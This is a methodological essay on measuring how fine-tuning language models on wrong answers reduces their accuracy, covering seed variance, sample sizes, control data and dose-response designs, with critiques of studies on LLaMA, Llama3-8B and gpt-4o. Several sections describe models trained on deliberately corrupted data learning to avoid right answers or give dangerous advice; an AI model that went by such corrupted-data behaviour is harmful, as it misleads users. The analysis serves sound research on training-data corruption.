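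Learning rate, the size of each weight update, also matters. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on RTE in two set-ups. Across five seeds, the standard deviation was 0.47 points at one learning rate and 18.22 points at twice that rate. (They call this figure a variance, but their formula takes the square root.) Two runs near chance and three at 85% would give a standard deviation of about 18 points. The two set-ups also used different data splits, so learning rate may not be the whole cause.

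Test size has a more predictable effect. If a tenth of the answers vary between right and wrong like independent coin tosses from run to run, the standard deviation of the score is 1.6 points on 100 questions and 0.5 on 1,000. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a surprisingly small spread for SFT, 0.4 to 0.7 points over five seeds, on a tool-use test with only 97 questions, where each answer is worth 1.03 points. If every answer were scored as simply right or wrong, the mean over five runs would also have to be a multiple of 1/485, but the reported mean of 61.1% falls between two such multiples, 61.0% and 61.2%. The scoring must have been more complicated, which makes the small spread hard to interpret.

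Many answers must have changed together to produce the Greek result, because even if every answer were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation on 1,000 questions would be under 2 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe how this can happen on the logic questions, where the options are true, false and unknown. In one model, changing the seed cut the share of "true" items answered correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model had shifted towards answering "unknown". They also suggest that the architecture may contribute. Their model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and runs with different seeds could train different ones. They had no conventional model to compare it with.

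Wrong answers may make training less stable. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Llama-2 was trained to classify reviews on data with 40% of the labels flipped. One additional seed showed no loss, another lost 11%, and a third collapsed entirely. If the wrong-answer runs vary more than the controls, the training term becomes (σ²_wrong + σ²_control)/S, and it makes sense to give the wrong-answer arm more of the runs. Estimating σ from the controls alone would then lead to too few runs.

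### Runs with the same score and different answers

Zhou and colleagues also compared their runs item by item, using all ten pairs of the five seeds. The comparison covered 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. They measured consistency as the share of items on which two runs give the same prediction. A stricter version counts only items that both runs get right.

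On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy averaged 90.3% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, but two runs disagreed on 7.8% of the items. If both runs have the same accuracy, about 3.9% of items go from right to wrong between them, and another 3.9% go from wrong to right. A forgetting rate of 4% between a correct-answer control and a wrong-answer run would therefore be no evidence of damage on this task. The right baseline is the forgetting rate between two controls with different seeds.

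The paper reports that both runs are correct on 52.3% of MRPC examples, which can't be right. When two runs disagree on a task with two options, one of them must be correct, so the share that both get right equals average accuracy minus half the disagreement rate. For MRPC that is 86.4%. The paper cites its lower figure as a sign that consistent predictions are often wrong. Its figures for most of the other two-option tasks fit the formula.

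Agreement was 98% on film reviews and 68% on COPA, a test of cause and effect with 400 training examples. Agreement tended to be higher on tasks with larger training sets, but the correlation was moderate (0.41). No seed was consistently better across tasks.

### Using the same seeds in both arms

A researcher can pair runs as well as questions by giving the wrong-answer run and its control the same seed, initial weights and data order. If ρ is the correlation between the paired scores, the training term becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ)/S. Pairing therefore makes the comparison more precise if ρ is positive and less precise if it is negative.

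In *How Small Can You Go?*, seed 42 gave the best score in eight configurations, from full fine-tuning down to the smallest LoRA matrices. Doubling the size of those smallest matrices raised accuracy by 7.2, 10.8 and 11.2 points for the three seeds. The standard deviation of the difference is 2.2 points when runs are paired by seed, but would be 7.5 if the two sets of runs were treated as unrelated.

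Pairing runs by seed doesn't always narrow the interval. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over 15 shared seeds, with the same initialisation and batch order in both arms. The correlation between the two arms was −0.36, so pairing widened the interval, though with only 15 pairs a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. A wrong-answer run and its control are more alike than LoRA and full fine-tuning, since only the answers differ, but wrong answers change every update and may soon make the two runs diverge. Sharing seeds is still worth doing because it requires no extra runs, provided the researcher decides on the paired analysis before seeing which interval is narrower.

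### Reporting every run and fixing the checkpoint

Choosing the best of several runs can make training variance look like an improvement. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. That is 0.8 points when the standard deviation is 0.7, and 5.1 points when it is 4.4. Dodge and colleagues showed this effect across many runs, the best of which scored 77.3% on RTE with BERT, about 7 points above earlier published results for the same model. In the HALDETECT study, the best of sixteen runs used 2,600 examples and seed 42, and had an error of 0.035. Three more runs on the same data had an average error of 0.0407.

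The same thing happens within a run when researchers save several checkpoints, or copies of the model from different points in training, and report the highest-scoring one. Dodge and colleagues found that the expected best score rose as they evaluated more often. This is especially harmful when measuring capability loss, because an early checkpoint may have been saved before most of the damage occurred. If the starting model counts as a checkpoint, the best score can never be lower than the starting score, so the method can't detect a loss. Reporting the worst checkpoint would exaggerate the loss.

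The simplest remedy is to commit in advance to using the final checkpoint, as Zhu and colleagues did. A researcher who needs to select a checkpoint can use separate validation questions and apply the same rule to both arms. *LODESTAR* (2026), a study of how to choose among a model's candidate answers, reports its runs well. It lists all three training runs, takes each at its final step, and uses the median run for its question-by-question tests.

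### How many seeds and questions for a 3-point loss?

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 3 points against a correct-answer control, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard error must be no more than 3/2.8, or 1.07 points, so the training and item terms of the variance must add up to no more than 1.15 squared points.

With a small training standard deviation of 0.7 points and three seeds per arm, the training term is 2 × 0.49/3 = 0.33 squared points, which leaves 0.82 for the questions. If a tenth of the answers switch between the arms, V is about 0.099, or 991 squared points, so the test needs 991/0.82 ≈ 1,210 questions. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

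| Training standard deviation | Seeds per arm | Questions if 10% of answers switch | Questions if 25% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 3 | 1,210 | 3,030 |
| 0.7 points | 5 | 1,040 | 2,620 |
| 1.5 points | 10 | 1,420 | 3,570 |
| 4.4 points | 40 | 5,510 | 13,840 |
| 4.4 points | 60 | 1,970 | 4,960 |

With the small standard deviation, the money is better spent on more questions than on a sixth or seventh seed. With the large one, each arm would need 34 seeds even with unlimited questions. These numbers are slightly too high if the switching rate comes from a single pair of runs, because the seed causes some of those switches and the training term already accounts for them. They are too low if σ is larger than expected.

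A pilot with several control runs gives a first estimate of σ. With three runs, the 95% interval for σ extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. With five runs, the interval is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and with ten it is 0.7 to 1.8 times. The pilot should also include a few wrong-answer runs, given what happened to Llama-2.

If most pilot runs score close together and a few collapse, average accuracy may be the wrong thing to compare. The researcher could instead count how often runs collapse in each arm, but detecting a rise in the collapse rate from 10% to 40% would take about 29 runs per arm.

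## Choosing the control data

More seeds and more questions make a comparison precise, but the control data determine what the comparison measures. Call the accuracy before training A₀, the accuracy after training on correct answers A_C, and the accuracy after training on wrong answers A_W. Then

A_W − A₀ = (A_C − A₀) + (A_W − A_C).

The fine-tuning effect, A_C − A₀, is the change that comes from training on this kind of data when all of it is correct. The error effect is A_W − A_C. The invented model fell from 70% to 62%. If its correct-answer control scores 66%, the 8-point fall consists of a fine-tuning effect of −4 points and an error effect of −4 points.

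A_C cancels out of the equation, so the equation holds for any value of A_C and we can't detect a bad control by checking the arithmetic. If the control answers are also shorter than the wrong ones, or come from a different author, the effects of those differences are counted as part of the error effect. An unrepresentative control run distorts both estimates. If another seed had given the control 64%, the same fall would have split into −6 and −2.

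### How much correct answers can change a score

The fine-tuning effect can be large even when the training answers are correct. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on GSM8K's human-written training solutions. Accuracy on the GSM8K test fell from 92.5% to 83.09%, a net loss of 124 questions out of 1,319. They also had the model write several solutions to each training problem and kept the first one that reached the right answer. After training on these solutions instead, the model scored 94.62%, a net gain of 28 questions over its original score. They attribute the drop to the human solutions disrupting a style of reasoning the model already had.

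The two runs may differ in more than who wrote the solutions, because the 94.62% comes from training on a mixture of seven tasks. Xie and colleagues also don't report how much the results vary across seeds. Still, the 11.5-point gap between the runs is larger than the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds in the Greek experiment.

Suppose this model scored 90% after training on wrong solutions it had written itself. The error effect would be +6.9 points against the control with human-written solutions, which would suggest that the mistakes helped, but −4.6 points against the self-written control. Chandra and colleagues found that model-written wrong solutions beat human-written correct ones, and their comparison has the same ambiguity because the solutions differ in both who wrote them and whether they are correct.

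Two sets of correct solutions to the same kind of problem can differ in style, and that difference can affect how well a model trained on them performs. In *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* (2023), models trained on solutions with finer steps did significantly better than models trained on the original solutions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Switching between the two styles in a prompt's examples made little difference, so the benefit seems to have required training.

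The choice of test questions can also change the fine-tuning effect. *Beyond Correctness* (He, Li et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on several sets of 616 solutions and tested it on 106 problems that the starting model had failed, so A₀ was zero. The model solved 29.2% of the problems after training on wrong solutions and 31.1% after training on randomly chosen correct ones. The decomposition is +29.2 = +31.1 − 1.9.

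The difference between the first and last scores doesn't show that the wrong solutions taught the model a great deal. The model had failed all of these problems before training, so its score on them could not fall, and almost any change to a model will turn some failures into successes. On a broader set of 735 problems, training on the random correct solutions lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 49.1%. The scores for each group of problems imply that the model gained about 43 correct answers and lost about 54.

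The error effect of −1.9 points is also doubtful, because the wrong solutions and the random correct ones came from different problems. The wrong solutions came from problems that the starting model failed at first and solved on a later attempt. He et al. also trained on correct solutions to problems from this same pool, and that run scored 45.3%. Using it as the control gives an error effect of −16.1 points. This control is better because the problems are more alike, though the solutions still differ in a way described below.

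### Six possible controls

| Control | What it helps to rule out | What can still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Little beyond the difficulty of the test | Anything that fine-tuning does |
| Correct answers to the same prompts | The subject, the prompts and the amount of training | The style and length of the answers |
| The model's own correct answers | An unfamiliar style, if the wrong answers are also its own | Harder questions in one arm |
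| Answers shuffled between prompts | The wording, length and frequency of the answers | The lost link between question and answer |
| Format-only examples | A new answer layout | New content, right or wrong |
| Unrelated text | Damage from updating the weights at all | The subject and form of the data |

Most experiments need the second or third of these, and the others help explain the result. Unrelated text is useful when the loss appears outside the trained subject. Gemma lost 17 points on general questions after training on correct data about industrial tools, so a loss of that size after training on wrong medical answers might not be caused by the errors.

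A wrong-answer run can score below its control because false answers damaged the model, or because the control learned something useful that the wrong-answer run had no chance to learn. Shuffled answers help distinguish these two explanations of the error effect. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) give a clear case of missed learning in *OraclePhys*. They trained Qwen3-8B to read a description of a steel building frame and rank its storeys by how far each would deform under a sideways load. An engineering simulation supplied the correct rankings. For the placebo run, they kept the descriptions and format but shuffled the rankings.

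The starting model picked out the most deformed storey in 25% of cases. This rose to 86% after training on correct rankings, and was 24% for the placebo model, which was trained on shuffled rankings. The error effect is therefore −62 points, but it reflects the placebo model's failure to learn the task, with little sign that the model lost any of the ability it started with.

The placebo did score lower on a harder version, in which the model must find the weakest storey after someone has strengthened another. Li and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy from 16% to 11% as degraded behaviour, but it amounts to about seven questions out of 150. Guessing would get about 18%, so the starting model had no measurable ability to lose.

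In the same study, the researchers also checked the effect of answer format without further training. One model was trained only on whether each frame passed a safety limit, and it named the right storey 15% of the time, well below the starting model. With two worked examples in the prompt, it scored 32% and the starting model scored 30%, so its apparent loss of capability was a failure to produce an unfamiliar kind of answer.

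Shuffling has limits as a control. If a task has two equally common labels, half the shuffled answers are still right. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) describes a stricter version for training on a teacher model's one-word choices. It keeps the same overall set of words, matches the prompts on difficulty, and requires the answer to differ from the teacher's on exactly half of them. Puduppully (2026) found in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that models trained on swapped reasoning traces remained highly accurate on problems like those in training, so a researcher can't assume that shuffling traces removes everything useful from them.

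### What has to match

Ideally, the two arms have the same prompts, author, answer length and format, number of updates, order of examples and seeds, because a mismatch in any one of these can produce a difference by itself. In the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, for instance, the only control that didn't reuse its counterpart's prompts also gave the most extreme control result.

Even a difference in the amount of training is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues compared SFT with a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers. SFT led by 8.7 points with each method's usual settings, but the lead shrank to 2.6 points when both methods used the same learning rate and number of updates.

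Qiu and Agarwal (2026) use closely matched controls in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. They tested whether training on corrections teaches a model to recover from its mistakes. They took Qwen3-4B's failed solutions to 100 problems and cut each one off after an error. The same model then wrote a correct continuation, with the worked solution and a repair instruction in its prompt. All the training answers were therefore correct, so the experiment isn't evidence about training on wrong answers, but its controls would work just as well for studying that.

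Training consisted of 48 updates on 32 examples each, so each correction appeared about 15 times. The model's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems fell from 60.4% to 53.2%. One might suspect that repeating so little data so many times would harm any model.

To test this, Qiu and Agarwal trained a control, Matched-SFT, with the same questions, batch size, number of updates, schedule, seeds and limit on answer length. The only planned change was to the training text, which was the shortest correct solution the starting model had written to the original question without help. The control scored 59.7%, so fine-tuning on a small repeated data set accounts for 0.71 points of the 7.25-point fall and the corrections account for 6.55 (the figures don't add exactly because of rounding). For the 8-billion-parameter model, the control rose by 0.86 points while the correction run fell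 by 2.42, so the corrections lowered the score by 3.28 points, more than the visible drop.

Matched-SFT still differed from the correction run because its answers started from a clean question, while the corrections started from a flawed half-solution. To remove this difference, the researchers had the starting model continue from the same 100 flawed openings without help, and it reached a correct answer from 76 of them. They trained one arm on these 76 continuations and another on the corrections for the same openings, matching the length of the training text example by example. Averaged over three seeds, the first arm scored 59.5% and the second 53.2%. The worst seed of the first arm beat the best seed of the second by more than 5 points. The gap must come from what the continuations contain, since both arms had the same openings and matched lengths.

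The same model wrote both sets of continuations, but its prompt included a solution and a repair instruction only for the harmful ones. Control data must therefore come from the same model and be written under matching instructions. If a researcher asks a model for deliberately wrong answers and uses its ordinary answers as the control, the two sets differ in instructions as well as correctness.

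Qiu and Agarwal also show how to match the amount of replacement data across arms in experiments that mix two kinds of training. They replaced the same 24 of the 48 batches in both arms, using corrections in one and the model's own correct solutions in the other. The model scored 56.5% with corrections and 60.7% with its own solutions.

### When wrong answers are less probable

A model that can answer a question correctly will usually give a wrong answer a low probability, and training on improbable text changes the model more. If the next token in a training answer has probability p, the gradient of the loss pushes up that token's score with strength 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 90% and 0.99 when p is 1%. Common training algorithms rescale their updates, so the weights won't necessarily move ten times as far, but a model trained on wrong answers can still end up further from the starting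 model than its control does.

Off-model fine-tuning, which means training on text the model wouldn't have generated, can lower accuracy on its own, as the GSM8K result suggests. If the wrong answers are less probable under the model than the correct answers in the control, the comparison overstates the harm done by the errors themselves. The two sets can't be matched perfectly on probability, because a model that is accurate on a subject tends to give wrong answers low probability. One remedy is to add a second control with correct text that is as improbable as the wrong answers, such as human-written solutions. If the wrong-answer run scores below both controls, unfamiliar text is a much weaker explanation for the loss.

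A model's own mistakes can have the opposite problem, changing the model less than the correct solutions do. He and colleagues took their wrong solutions from greedy decoding and their correct solutions to the same pool of problems from later random samples. The greedy solutions were probably more typical of the model, so training on them would have changed it less. The test consisted entirely of problems the model had previously failed, where almost any change helps, so a smaller change would mean fewer problems newly solved. Part of the 16-point error effect could therefore be due to this smaller change.

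The model's average loss on each data set before training shows how far apart the two arms are. Chandra and colleagues plot the loss throughout training, and it starts higher for human-written solutions than for model-written ones with either right or wrong final answers.

### When wrong answers are more varied

Most mathematics questions have one right final answer and many wrong ones. If the wrong answers in the training data follow no pattern, the model has no consistent false rule to learn, and the estimate may be too low for the effect of a consistent misconception. Training on errors that all come from one rule, such as multiplying where the solution should divide, measures that effect instead and may well reduce capability more.

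Repetition matters even when every answer is correct. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model trained repeatedly on the same correct solutions, all written by the starting model, lost more of its reasoning accuracy during later fine-tuning. Another model was trained on the same problems, in the same order and equally often, but with a different correct solution each time. Varying the solutions prevented the added loss in every setting where the researchers tested it.

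Unequal repetition in the two data sets can bias the comparison in either direction. If a researcher repeats a few wrong answers to fill one data set, while the control has thousands of distinct correct answers, some of the harm from repetition will be counted as harm from errors. If the correct answers repeat and the wrong ones don't, the comparison will understate the harm from errors. A researcher only needs to count the distinct texts in each data set to detect the imbalance, but its effect may not appear until a later round of training.

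### When filtering selects harder questions

The easiest way to get wrong answers is to have a model attempt many questions and sort its answers by whether they are correct. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. With one attempt per question, 60% of the answers are right. Hard questions make up 25% of the right answers and 87.5% of the wrong ones. Comparing runs trained on the two sets therefore partly measures the effect of training on hard questions instead of easy ones.

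In *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), models trained only on correct solutions scored 20.8% on a programming benchmark when the training problems were easy and 25.8% when they were hard. At a given difficulty, adding incorrect solutions changed the score by about a point at most. Filtering for wrong answers favors hard questions, so if hard questions are good training material, as they were here, training on the filtered set will look less harmful than it should. Questions far beyond the model's ability could have the opposite effect.

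In the same experiment, adding incorrect solutions lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 4.8 points when the training problems were easy and raised it by 1.7 points when they were hard. AIME has only 30 problems, so these changes equal about 1.5 and 0.5 problems. The proposed explanation for the difference in sign is that mistakes on hard problems offer a useful contrast. The difference is a good reason to match the control data for difficulty, but it isn't strong evidence that errors help.

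Filtering also changes how many examples are available. On GSM8K, Chandra and colleagues had 6,913 correct solutions and only 594 incorrect ones, so they randomly chose 594 of the correct ones to equalise the numbers. The correct-answer arm therefore covered typical problems, while the wrong-answer arm covered problems that a 27-billion-parameter model had answered incorrectly. The two arms were more closely matched on programming tasks, where 250 of the 354 tasks in the correct-answer arm also appeared in the wrong-answer arm.

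The filter can mark correct answers as wrong. Qiu and Agarwal had language models recheck a sample of continuations that an automatic checker had marked wrong. Excluding ambiguous cases, the judges rated between 16% and 65% of them correct, depending on the size of the model that wrote them. A data set with that many false labels would mix right answers with wrong ones, making the errors look less harmful than they are. Rechecking a few hundred examples by hand would reveal the problem.

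### Making both versions for the same question

To remove the difference in difficulty between the arms, researchers can sample several solutions to each question and keep only the questions with at least one right and one wrong solution. Each question then contributes one solution to each arm. In the example above, with eight attempts per question, 57% of the easy questions and 94% of the hard ones would qualify. The set would lean towards hard questions, but equally in both arms. The result would apply only to questions the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

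Pairs of correct and incorrect solutions still won't match perfectly. Incorrect solutions are rare on easy questions and correct ones are rare on hard questions, so one solution in a pair will often be longer or less probable than the other. A researcher can choose the pair closest in length and loss from the available samples, but this may select unusual solutions.

Editing gives closer pairs. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) describes prompting a language model to correct another model's answer with as few changes as possible, so the two versions share most of their text. Editing can also turn a correct solution into an incorrect one, as when Misra and colleagues changed one step and carried the mistake through to the end. Both methods edit only one version in each pair. To balance this, the editor can also rewrite a step in the other version without changing whether it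 is right.

People can also correct the answers, though this adds a second author to the data. *Can I understand what I create?* (2024) fine-tuned models on question-and-answer data that the models had generated, once with unchecked answers and once with human-corrected ones. Accuracy on GSM8K rose in every case except GPT-3.5 trained on the unchecked data. The unchecked set may have contained many right answers, which would make this a weak test of training on wrong ones.

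One writer could also produce both versions from the same instruction, such as "write a solution that ends in this number", with the right number in one case and a plausible wrong number in the other. The writer then has a target in both cases, which avoids the mismatch seen with the helped and unhelped continuations. The wrong solutions may still contain an awkward jump where the reasoning has to reach a false result. A researcher could find these jumps by comparing the starting model's loss on each step, then discard the pairs in which the wrong version stands out most.

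## Experiments that vary the share of wrong answers

A researcher who has both a right and a wrong answer to every question can also train on mixtures of the two. A dose-response experiment raises the share of wrong answers, for example from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, while keeping the questions and the number of examples fixed. The researcher then plots held-out accuracy against the share of wrong answers. The run at 0% is the correct-answer control. The plot should show the starting model separately from the curve, because that model has had none of this fine-tuning.

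If the dataset size is fixed, raising the share of wrong answers also removes right ones, and either change could lower the score. In a set of 20,000 examples, going from 0% to 75% wrong adds 15,000 wrong answers and removes 15,000 right ones. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on only the 5,000 remaining right answers would help separate the two effects. If that copy scored as low as the one trained on the full mixture, the wrong answers would probably have done little harm beyond replacing right ones.

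The shape of the curve also depends on how the model picks its answers. Suppose a model learns to match the proportions in its training data, which consist of four-option questions with the wrong option chosen at random. If 60% of the answers are wrong, the model gives the right option a probability of 40% and each wrong option 20%. If it always picks the most probable option, it still gets every question right. The right option stops being the most probable only when 1 − w < w/3, where w is the share of wrong answers, so accuracy stays at 100% until w reaches 75% and then drops to zero. With k options the threshold is (k − 1)/k, which is 50% for true-or-false questions. It is also 50% for any k if all the wrong answers to a given question are the same option. If the model instead samples its answers according to their probabilities, its accuracy is 1 − w, which falls linearly as w rises.

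Real models don't match proportions this exactly, and they also have knowledge from pretraining. Still, a sharp threshold in a dose-response curve may come from the decoding method rather than from a sudden change in what the model has learned.

### False answers and LLaMA

*Unveiling Imitation Learning* (Cho, 2024) used this design on the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2, two open models from 2023. The training set, FACO (Falsity-Controllable), has about 20,000 questions from nine existing data sets on science, common sense, reasoning and programming. For most questions, ChatGPT wrote one explanation for the right option and one for a randomly chosen wrong option. Programming questions have no options, so Cho used the answer to a different question as the false one. Answers that were false when the share was 25% stayed false at every higher share, so the choice of which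 questions to corrupt added less noise to the comparison.

Cho trained each model for five passes through the data and tested it on 16 benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy and some of the individual scores, in percent.

| | Untrained | 0% false | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1, average | 53.6 | 54.7 | 52.8 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 48.0 |
| LLaMA 2, average | 56.2 | 57.0 | 55.8 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 45.7 |
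| LLaMA 1, MMLU | 45.7 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 26.5 |
| LLaMA 2, MMLU | 55.1 | 57.5 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 49.3 | 19.7 |
| LLaMA 2, conceptual combinations | 66.0 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 43.7 | 15.5 |
| LLaMA 2, WinoGrande | 72.5 | 67.0 | 66.1 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 62.4 |
| LLaMA 2, HellaSwag | 80.8 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 77.9 | 78.5 | 77.8 |

Cho trained a control on correct answers, so we can separate the effect of fine-tuning itself from the effect of wrong answers. When all the answers were false, LLaMA 2's average score was 10.5 points lower than before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning itself raised the average by 0.8 points, and the wrong answers lowered it by 11.3. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a sentence refers back to, fine-tuning on correct answers lowered the score by 5.5 points, and making all the answers false lowered it by another 4.7.

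Cho reports no repeated runs, so differences of a point or two on a single benchmark are weak evidence. The downward trend in the average is much more certain. If the false share made no difference, each model's five averages would be equally likely to fall in any of 120 orders, and the chance of both models showing a steady decline would be 1 in 14,400.

Training on false answers lowered scores on some tests far more than others. LLaMA 2 lost 53 points between the first and last runs on conceptual combinations, a test of what phrases and invented words mean, but its HellaSwag score changed by less than a point. The subjects of the false answers don't explain the difference. WinoGrande and OpenBookQA were both among the nine sources of training data, and the OpenBookQA score fell by only 2 points, while MMLU wasn't a source and its score fell by 38. One possible explanation, which Cho doesn't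 test, is the scoring method. Researchers usually score HellaSwag and WinoGrande by which sentence the model assigns a higher probability, so a model could learn to choose false options in a quiz and still rate sensible sentences as likely.

LLaMA 2's MMLU curve looks much like the one the proportion-matching model predicts. MMLU questions have four options, and 29.5 of the 37.8 points lost are lost between 75% and 100% false answers. Cho summarises each curve by the correlation between the score and the false share, which hides this shape. The correlation also doesn't show the size of the loss, because it measures how close the curve is to a straight line. It is −0.83 for MMLU and −0.99 for PIQA, a test of physical common sense on which the score fell by only 2.6 points.

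The final MMLU score is 5 points below the 25% expected from guessing. With about 14,000 questions, that gap is too large to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. A model that had only lost the ability to answer would score about 25%. To score lower, it must use some information about which option is right to avoid that option. The guessing formula in the section on scoring implies that the 0% model could answer 43% of the questions without guessing. If the fully corrupted model avoided the right option on all of these and guessed on the rest, it would score 14%. Its actual score is about halfway between 14% and 25%.

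Cho describes this as learning to lie, and gives examples of easy questions that the model must have been able to answer. When asked which planet humans live on, it chose the Sun and gave the Sun's size as a reason. Such answers are evidence that much of the drop in score didn't come from lost knowledge, which fits Cho's finding that retraining on correct answers restored most of the score. They aren't evidence that the model intended to deceive, because it could give them just by avoiding the right option.

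Cho also concludes that stronger models are more sensitive to false data, because LLaMA 2 started higher and ended lower. But compared with their own controls, LLaMA 2 clearly lost more than LLaMA 1 only when 75% or 100% of the answers were false. With 25% false answers, LLaMA 1 lost 2.0 points and LLaMA 2 lost 1.2. With 50%, they lost 2.7 and 2.9. Two models with one run per condition are also weak evidence for a rule about model strength.

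When all the training answers were false, average accuracy kept falling over the five training passes, but at lower shares of false answers Cho found no consistent decline. Each test question came after 5 to 25 solved examples. Such examples normally have correct answers, which may have made the models more likely to answer correctly, so testing without them could show a larger drop in accuracy.

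### When every training answer is wrong and accuracy rises

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, got a different result with logic puzzles. Each puzzle has several characters, who are either knights, who always tell the truth, or knaves, who always lie. Each character makes one statement, and the solver must work out which each one is. An answer counts as correct only if it identifies every character correctly.

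The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B on up to 1,000 puzzles of a given size, with answers but no reasoning, and tested it on new ones. To make a wrong answer for a puzzle with N people, they picked a random number from 1 to N and reversed the roles of that many people. Even when every training answer was wrong, Llama3-8B gradually improved on new puzzles over many passes through the data. GPT-4o-mini, trained on five-person puzzles, didn't improve when all the answers were wrong, and it got worse on easier puzzles with two to four people. It improved when half the answers or fewer were wrong.

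Xie and colleagues suggest that Llama3-8B learned from the roles that were still right. In a five-person puzzle, the number of reversed roles is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, so on average only two of the five roles in the training data are right. That is 40%, less than the 50% a coin toss would give. For N people, the expected share of correct roles is (N − 1)/(2N), which is 25% for two people, 44% for eight, and always below one half.

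Mixing in puzzles with fully correct answers raises the share. These are the expected values for five people:

| Puzzles with a wrong answer | Roles that are right | Complete answers that are right | Complete answers with every role reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85% | 75% | 5% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 55% | 25% | 15% |
| 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% |

When all the training answers are wrong, the most common answer is the one with every role reversed. No other pattern of errors makes up more than 4% of the data. A model that imitated the data perfectly and gave its most probable answer would therefore reverse every role and score zero. So the partly correct answers can't explain the improvement by themselves, although they fit GPT-4o-mini's results reasonably well.

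Some of the gain could also come from learning to commit to a complete answer. Before training, Llama3-8B solved almost none of the three-person puzzles, whereas guessing a role for each person would get 12.5% right. But this can't explain all of the gain, because gains also appear when the prompt includes a solved example, which already demonstrates the format.

The other possibility is that the model learned to work out the right roles and then reverse them. Predicting reversed roles takes the same logic as predicting right ones. If the habit of reversing is tied to the prompts used in training, the model might apply the logic without the reversal when given a different prompt. This is speculative, but it is consistent with Xie and colleagues' finding that the improvement appeared especially when they gave a solved example or asked for step-by-step reasoning. A control with roles assigned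 by coin toss would be a good test. Such data would contain more right roles than the "100% wrong" data but would teach nothing about the logic. If Llama3-8B improved just as much after training on them, it would be unlikely that either the right roles or the reversed ones caused the improvement.

The contrast between the two models also does not show that a stronger model is harmed more. GPT-4o-mini solved 63% of two-person puzzles and 42% of three-person puzzles before training, so its accuracy had room to fall, while Llama3-8B's had little. The amount of training also differed, with up to 50 passes for Llama3-8B and 5 for GPT-4o-mini.

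### GPT-4o with 10% to 90% wrong answers

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned a larger commercial model, gpt-4o, on answers to open-ended questions about code, finance, health and law. Each training set had 6,000 examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. The rest were obviously wrong in some runs and subtly wrong in others, except in code, where they were always obviously wrong. The trained models made both kinds of error. When 90% of its training answers were obviously wrong, the finance model advised a future parent to put all their money in high-risk stocks. When 90% of its training answers were subtly wrong, the law model wrote that US patent priority goes to the first person to invent, which used to be the law.

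The researchers then asked each model about 100 new questions on the same subject, and a language model rated each answer excellent, good, acceptable, poor or dangerous. The table combines the poor and dangerous answers, using the counts in the paper's appendix.

| Poor or dangerous answers | Untrained | 10% wrong | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, obvious errors | 4% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 29% | 49% |
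| Finance, obvious | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 58% | 85% |
| Finance, subtle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 67% |
| Health, obvious | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 56% | 77% |
| Health, subtle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 84% |
| Law, obvious | 0% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 41% | 90% |
| Law, subtle | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 85% |

The increase at high shares of wrong answers is too large to be due to the choice of questions. Even the 8 bad answers about law at 50% are unlikely to be chance, since the untrained model gave none. If both models answered the same questions, McNemar's test gives p = 0.008. At 10% and 25% wrong, the results are compatible with either no harm or a little, because a model that gives no bad answers to 100 questions could still have a true rate of up to about 3%. For the subtle errors in finance and health, the limit is closer to 6%, because those counts add up to only about 50 answers per model.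 Ouyang and colleagues don't explain why the other half are missing.

The number of excellent answers, by contrast, fell sharply when 10% of the training answers were obviously wrong and changed little as that share grew. In finance, the model gave 89 excellent answers before fine-tuning, and 16, 14 and 17 after training with 10%, 25% and 50% obviously wrong answers. With subtle errors, the share of excellent answers was 12% after training with 10% wrong answers and 27% with 50%. In law, the count fell from 78 to 9 with 10% obvious errors and was 6 with 50%.

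A loss that doesn't grow with the share of wrong answers looks more like an effect of fine-tuning itself than of the errors. For example, the training answers may have been shorter or plainer than gpt-4o's usual ones, and the judge may have scored that style lower. The experiment can't settle this because it has no control model fine-tuned only on correct answers. Ouyang and colleagues instead use gpt-4o without fine-tuning as the point for 100% correct data in their graphs. If a model trained on 6,000 correct finance answers also gave about 16 excellent ones, the first 10% of errors had no effect on that score, whereas a result of 85 would mean those errors were very harmful.

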